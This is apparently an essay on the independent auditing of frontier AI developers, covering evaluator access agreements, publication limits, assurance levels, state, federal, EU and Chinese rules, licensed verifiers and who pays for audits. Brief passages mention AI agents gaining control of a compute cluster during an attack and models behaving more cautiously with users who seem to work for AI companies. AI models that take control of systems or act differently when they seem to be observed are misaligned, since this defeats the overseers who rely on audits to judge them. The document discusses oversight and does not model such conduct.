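OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they gave "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Critics said the agreements were much narrower than what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

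The terms support the critics. Apollo can have substantive discussions only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches it, whereas an employee doesn't normally need the company's permission to speak to a colleague. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access also covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property.

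In October, before its assessment of OpenAI, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's agreed scope is "less expansive" than that proposal. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the quoted wording comes from OpenAI.

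Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether companies follow their own safety practices, but thezvi points out that none of the four initial assessments at OpenAI does this. Transluce's second assessment, planned for 2027, may come closest because it would include information about how test results influence decisions to release a model.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It presents the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls, and thezvi accepts that they may well satisfy that accord. But the accord is separate from the promise Altman made in September. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI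 dismissed in October, both criticized the company's conduct. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why they had to.

Both men have a grievance, but the terms of the agreements support what they say. OpenAI had not provided employee-like access by the end of November, though it may do so later, since it calls the agreements a first phase.

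Companies have reasons for caution. Evaluators often work with several developers, and companies fear that the evaluators' staff could carry secrets to a rival. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in the year. These concerns justify using company devices, keeping records on site and excluding some secrets, but they don't justify letting OpenAI choose whom the evaluators interview. Anthropic has similar secrets, yet it encourages its staff to share information with METR.

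### What evaluators may publish

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer tells Apollo a monitor failed for two weeks in August. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can publish the finding. If the logs are outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it declined to attest to something, and perhaps which conclusion was weakened, but not that the monitor was down.

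The rule has some justification. Employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a remark is weak evidence for a public accusation. A formal statement from OpenAI would also be stronger evidence than an engineer's recollection, because the company would have to answer for it if it proved false. But the rule applies most strictly to facts that only insiders know, which are the main reason for talking to insiders. It may also let OpenAI learn what an employee revealed. After the October dismissals, some staff will probably be careful about what they say to Apollo.

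A less restrictive rule could deal with errors employees make in interviews. Apollo could give OpenAI a week to correct any claim based on an interview, then publish the claim with OpenAI's reply beside it.

In some cases, developers have loosened their control over what evaluators publish. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and METR can now publish its judgement of Anthropic's practices without approval. But METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over publication, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

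Redaction can still hide important evidence, because the facts companies most want to keep secret are often relevant to safety. A developer's training methods, for example, are a commercial secret and also the most likely explanation for a model's misbehavior. The signatories of the open letter accept intellectual property as a ground for redaction, so even an agreement that met all their conditions would leave this problem. METR's right to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions is a good partial remedy, since a company that redacted too much would attract attention. AVERI's double-blind pilot with Google had no such protection, because only Google received the findings.

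The open letter's signatories included Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and two of his colleagues, all in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted an agreement that gave it six weeks, allowed only approved staff to take part and gave it no right to publish results on models that OpenAI uses internally. This shows how little power evaluators have to enforce even the conditions they call a minimum. It doesn't make Transluce insincere, because if it had held out for the letter's conditions, OpenAI could have invited another group or nobody, and the public would have learned less.

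Evaluators have little protection from retaliation. METR funds its own work, so OpenAI can't punish it by stopping payment, but any developer can leave an evaluator out of the next round of testing. The evaluator would find it hard to prove that its last report was the cause.

### How much rests on the company's word

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues at AVERI define, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are a way of describing how far an auditor has to trust the company. They run from short audits of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even against a company trying to deceive the auditor. Take OpenAI's assurance to METR that the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were unredacted. At each level, an auditor would treat that statement roughly as follows:

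1. At AAL-1, the auditor looks for obvious signs that the statement is false, finds none, and tells readers that it relied on the company.
2. At AAL-2, the auditor has enough access to internal records to check some of the transcripts against their source.
3. At AAL-3, the auditor has followed the company's systems for long enough to confirm most of the statement without the company's help.
4. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may have altered the records, and relies only on evidence that the company could not have changed.

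METR went somewhat beyond the first level by tracing random messages back to the agents that wrote them. In the final check, it succeeded for 99 of 100 messages, which is strong evidence that the collection was nearly complete. But OpenAI had also supplied the message board, as a copy made on 20 July, after agents had gained control of a cluster that stored such data. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the copy in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. It could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't take any from OpenAI's systems itself.

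OpenAI's November agreements mostly belong at the first level, since they cover limited periods and subjects that the company has agreed to. METR's work at Anthropic could reach the second level, because its staff can inspect internal systems directly and talk to employees without Anthropic choosing them. They would still have to rely on Anthropic's account of its models' architecture, unless Anthropic judged a particular risk serious enough to share the details.

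## Legal requirements and ways to pay for independent audits

An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation can't insist on more time, more records or the right to publish. A law could require developers to grant these, but most of the rules in place by December 2026 let developers judge the safety of their own systems and only require them to put that judgement in writing.

| Regime | What the company decides for itself | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
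|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Whether its product meets the legal requirements | None before sale | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Its risk thresholds, tests and release decisions | None required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | None required | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Its safety controls and the standards for them | An external auditor that the company hires | Voluntary; companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
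| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Whether its model's risk is acceptable | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | What its safety framework promises | A yearly independent audit of whether it keeps the promises | Signed in July 2026; audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| China's filing system | A first assessment against a national standard | Officials test the service before launch | In force since August 2023 |

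The EU AI Act's internal-control route is close to pure self-certification, and it covers most of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers. The provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the product as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. National authorities can demand the documents later. Some biometric systems and many medical devices that contain AI need an outside assessor.

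These providers must at least meet requirements that a legislature wrote, but the EU postponed the duties from August 2026, partly because the detailed technical standards were late.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test those models. MINT Research notes that they must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can skip the outside test if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. The developer runs that search itself and, if it finds no one, must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

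California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe how far outsiders took part in their assessments. A developer that used no outsiders can meet the last requirement by saying so.

Illinois goes further, but its auditors will check compliance with the developer's own framework, which may be as thin as the one Anthropic wrote for California.

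China's system gives officials the most direct role. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a provider tests it against a national standard. The 2024 version required at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers to be acceptable and the model to refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden questions. The internet regulator's local office then runs its own tests, and the national office decides whether to register the service. The company can't certify itself, but the tests mostly concern content that the state forbids, including criticism of the state, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

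### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company is to adopt controls over its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and send the reports to an independent board committee. Listed companies control their accounts in a similar way.

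The accord has no penalties. It also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". However, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

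On 3 December, the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have written the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

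The accord may still make a difference at companies with weak safety records. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, got some of the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index, and any auditor would probably be an improvement there.

The government also tests models itself, under a separate voluntary framework that it keeps secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about it. If a company announces that it passed, the public won't know what the test required.

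### False statements, fines and whistleblowers

California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it could in principle apply to a report in which every number is accurate. New York also prohibits false statements, and its maximum fine is $3 million for repeat violations, while California's is $1 million for any violation.

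European fines are larger. A company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover. Fines for breaking the main duties for high-risk systems or general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, enough to influence a release decision if the company thinks the authorities will find out.

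Employees are often the only people who could alert the authorities. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors every quarter.

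Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on California's list of recipients for protected disclosures by employees. The law would therefore probably not have covered the conversations with outsiders that came up in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, though it might cover any complaints they made internally. If one of them sued, claiming to have been dismissed for such complaints, OpenAI would have to give its reasons under oath instead of through a spokesperson.

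New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the state's general law. Connecticut has a narrower AI law that concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities fail to act. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States. A June 2026 discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have extended the leading states' protections against retaliation to the whole country, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

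### Licensed verifiers

Some reformers want the government to set safety outcomes and license private firms to check that developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this idea "regulatory markets", and bills usually call the firms independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the Institute for Law and AI, supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers can keep up.

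The most detailed version is U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that succeeded the June draft. In its July text, developers that took in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need a yearly third-party audit of compliance with their own frameworks. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an IVO, which would judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The process has six steps:

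1. An applicant for a licence submits its testing methods and the qualifications of its staff to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same moment. It has to describe any limits on its access.
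4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. The developer publishes the report within 30 days, with redactions. Federal and participating state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model.

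This would fix several weaknesses of today's contracts. OpenAI could no longer approve which staff an IVO interviews, and an official would settle disputes over redaction. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million.

The bill's standard is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill includes no method for weighing a faster search for medicines against a small chance of a pandemic. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic one.

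California and Connecticut tried milder versions. California's SB 813, which the nonprofit Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. This version is safer to experiment with because certification will help a company defend itself in court without fully protecting it, so an injured person can still argue that the certificate was wrong.

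### Can licensing and competition keep verifiers strict?

The Institute for Law and AI objects that in all these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, but a verifier's income would still come from the industry it must be independent of. The market would also be tiny. If six companies needed an IVO and five firms held licences, four of the five would probably have a single client, and could lose all their business over a strict report. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, makes a similar complaint from the accounting profession, that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification.

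Supporters reply that verifiers could lose their licences. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, promises "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill requires revocation of an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a fix. Competition could also lower costs and improve methods.

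However, verifiers compete to be hired by developers, who may not want the strictest one. Outcomes are also weak evidence of a verifier's quality when disasters are rare. If a badly protected model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the verifier that approved it has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years. The threat of losing their certification did not stop pollution auditors in Gujarat from filing false reports.

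The bill contains a better remedy but doesn't require its use. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did these assessments, unannounced and on a random sample of reports, they would resemble the repeat readings that helped make Gujarat's auditors honest.

The bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO that approved a model which then destroyed $100 billion of property would owe no damages. The bill forbids IVOs from lying in reports, and the Under Secretary could revoke the licence of one that did, but it sets no fine. Some protection is reasonable, since Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*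 explains that open-ended liability discourages firms from entering the field. But immunity for carelessness removes one of the few pressures on an IVO to resist its client's wishes.

The bill had not become law by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Trump opposes federal legislation, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so supporters would need many Republican votes or for Trump to change his mind.

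The June draft also contained a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how developers build AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress would then have replaced the audit requirement Illinois has already enacted with a federal scheme that had not yet licensed any verifiers. The newsletter Transformer reports that the versions before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

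### Who should pay?

| Who pays and who chooses | Who gains from a lenient result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays and chooses | The company, and the auditor that wants to keep its client | Gujarat's old rules; higher bond ratings after issuers began to pay |
| Company pays, someone else chooses | The company | Gujarat's present system, though nobody has measured its effect as carefully as the trial's |
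| Pooled industry fund | Every contributing company | Gujarat's trial, which paid auditors from a central pool; nothing yet from AI |
| Government | Companies, and officials who want the industry to grow | Good results from British and American AI testers; mixed results from aviation |
| Insurers | The company, and an insurer competing for premiums until a claim arrives | Steam boilers; nothing yet from AI |
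| Philanthropy | The company, and an evaluator that wants another invitation | METR's report on the Hugging Face attack |

The cheapest reform is to let the company keep paying for the audit but not choose the auditor. According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", along with pooled funding. A regulator could draw an auditor by lot from a licensed list and fix the fee, as Gujarat's regulator now does. The auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the client, because the client couldn't choose to hire it again. This depends on having enough competent auditors. If one firm understands biological risk far better than the rest, a lottery would sometimes assign a less qualified one.

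*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The paper compares these sums with the average audit fees of America's largest listed companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors who had worked with a single company for too long.

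Paying assessors from a pool of developer contributions means they no longer depend on one client. However, all developers still have an interest in avoiding alarming findings, and they can cut voluntary contributions after a bad year. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy collected by a regulator would be much harder for the industry to use as leverage.

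Governments already test AI models without charging for the evaluations. According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and many on versions with fewer safeguards. But developers supply these models under voluntary agreements, so officials still need the companies' cooperation even though they don't take their money.

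The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person and injured several in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection companies, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which were dangerous, and one explosion rarely bankrupted anyone. An AI catastrophe, however, might be unprecedented and could lead to claims on every policy at once. Insurers also have a financial incentive to prevent only the losses they cover. If a policy covers $1 billion and the accident costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 2 percent of the loss. Insurance therefore looks more promising for ordinary failures, such as a faulty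 hiring tool, than for the disasters that most concern regulators of frontier AI.

Philanthropists have paid for much of the independent work so far. Their funding creates no commercial interest in a pass, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. Donors can also have strong views about AI. Eastland reports that Trump officials distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. An evaluator whose donors expect danger may have a reason to find it, which would make false alarms more likely than false assurances.

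### The industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation financed by the American brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules for these firms and fines those that break the rules. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported on 15 September that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The dates agreed with the White House in December don't include one for this body, although the accord commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on best practices.

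FINRA is a hard model to copy. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and must approve most of its rules. An AI body with voluntary members and no public supervisor would be closer to a trade association. The three founders could also write standards that suit their own methods and burden smaller rivals.

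Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals would have a strong incentive to look for flaws because they would gain from a harsh result. But if the same few companies tested each other repeatedly, they might go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. Each would also learn its competitors' weaknesses.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, partly imposes that requirement. A developer must explain its repairs to its verifier, and the government can stop the model if the danger is imminent.

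### Scarce auditors, secrets and capture

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because "if there's a development role that's not reflected in the audit team", nobody can audit it. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, concedes in an essay that the field has no shared rules on independence and no accreditation to show customers which firms are competent. If a law required thorough audits next year, some would probably be shallow.

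Many people with the skills to audit AI models have worked for the developers or hope to. Under draft rules of March 2026, the European Commission would consider contracts and other ties that the experts it appoints to examine general-purpose models had with developers in the previous 12 months. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, points out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in industry in the past three years, and that the EU's food safety agency requires its experts to declare their interests from the past five.

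Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, recommends letting evaluators come straight from AI companies until August 2028 because so few are available. In return, he wants experts to publish their interests and stay out of the industry for a year after they finish. Koivula and Tlaie note that an assessor who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, so an unfavourable report would cost the assessor money. A sensible rule would require such assessors to sell their shares or bar them from assessing that company.

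The FRONTIER Act would let developers protect their secrets by imposing security rules on auditors, such as allowing them to read documents only on the premises. Rotating auditors makes secrets harder to keep, because more people learn each company's methods. But keeping the same auditors in the building for years can weaken their independence. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving auditors a desk beside the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

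Model behavior can also complicate an audit. Transluce's researchers reported in August 2026 that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user seems to be, and were more cautious with users who seemed to work for AI companies. The effects were small on average. An auditor can reduce them by posing as an ordinary user, and the Commission's draft would let the Commission make developers switch off logs that could reveal its tests.

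Small firms can rarely spread the cost of an audit. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold would have revenue of about $17 million a year and spend at least $333 million a year on AI. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 30 percent of the developer's revenue but add only 1.5 percent to its costs. The burden would be far heavier for a ten-person company selling a hiring tool, which is a fair reason for the EU to let such companies assess themselves. As a middle option, authorities could test a random sample of these products after they go on sale.

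Having government do all the audits wouldn't end the conflict of interest, because officials can have their own reasons to want models to pass. Trump has praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and rising investment in AI has supported the American economy and stock market. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the president as hostile to anything that could hold the industry back. Uuk also warns that regulators lose independence when they rely on the same few companies for data, computing power and expertise. An official who hopes to work for a developer and tests its model with its own tools has much the same incentives as an auditor the developer pays.

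Publication is the best protection against this, but governments have been reluctant to provide for it. The American testing framework is secret. The Commission's draft doesn't require publication of its evaluators' findings, though Uuk wants it to. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the reports that verifiers send to the government from freedom-of-information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted copies. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.
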